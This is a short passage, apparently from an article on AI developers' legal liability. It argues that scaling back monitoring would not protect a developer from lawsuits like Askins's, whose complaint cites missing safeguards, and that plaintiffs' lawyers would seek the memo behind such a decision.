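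Monitoring less would not protect a developer from suits like Askins's either. Her complaint lists safeguards that she says were feasible but were inadequate or missing, and a company that had dismantled its monitoring would have fewer of them. Her lawyers would probably begin by requesting the company's memo explaining that decision.
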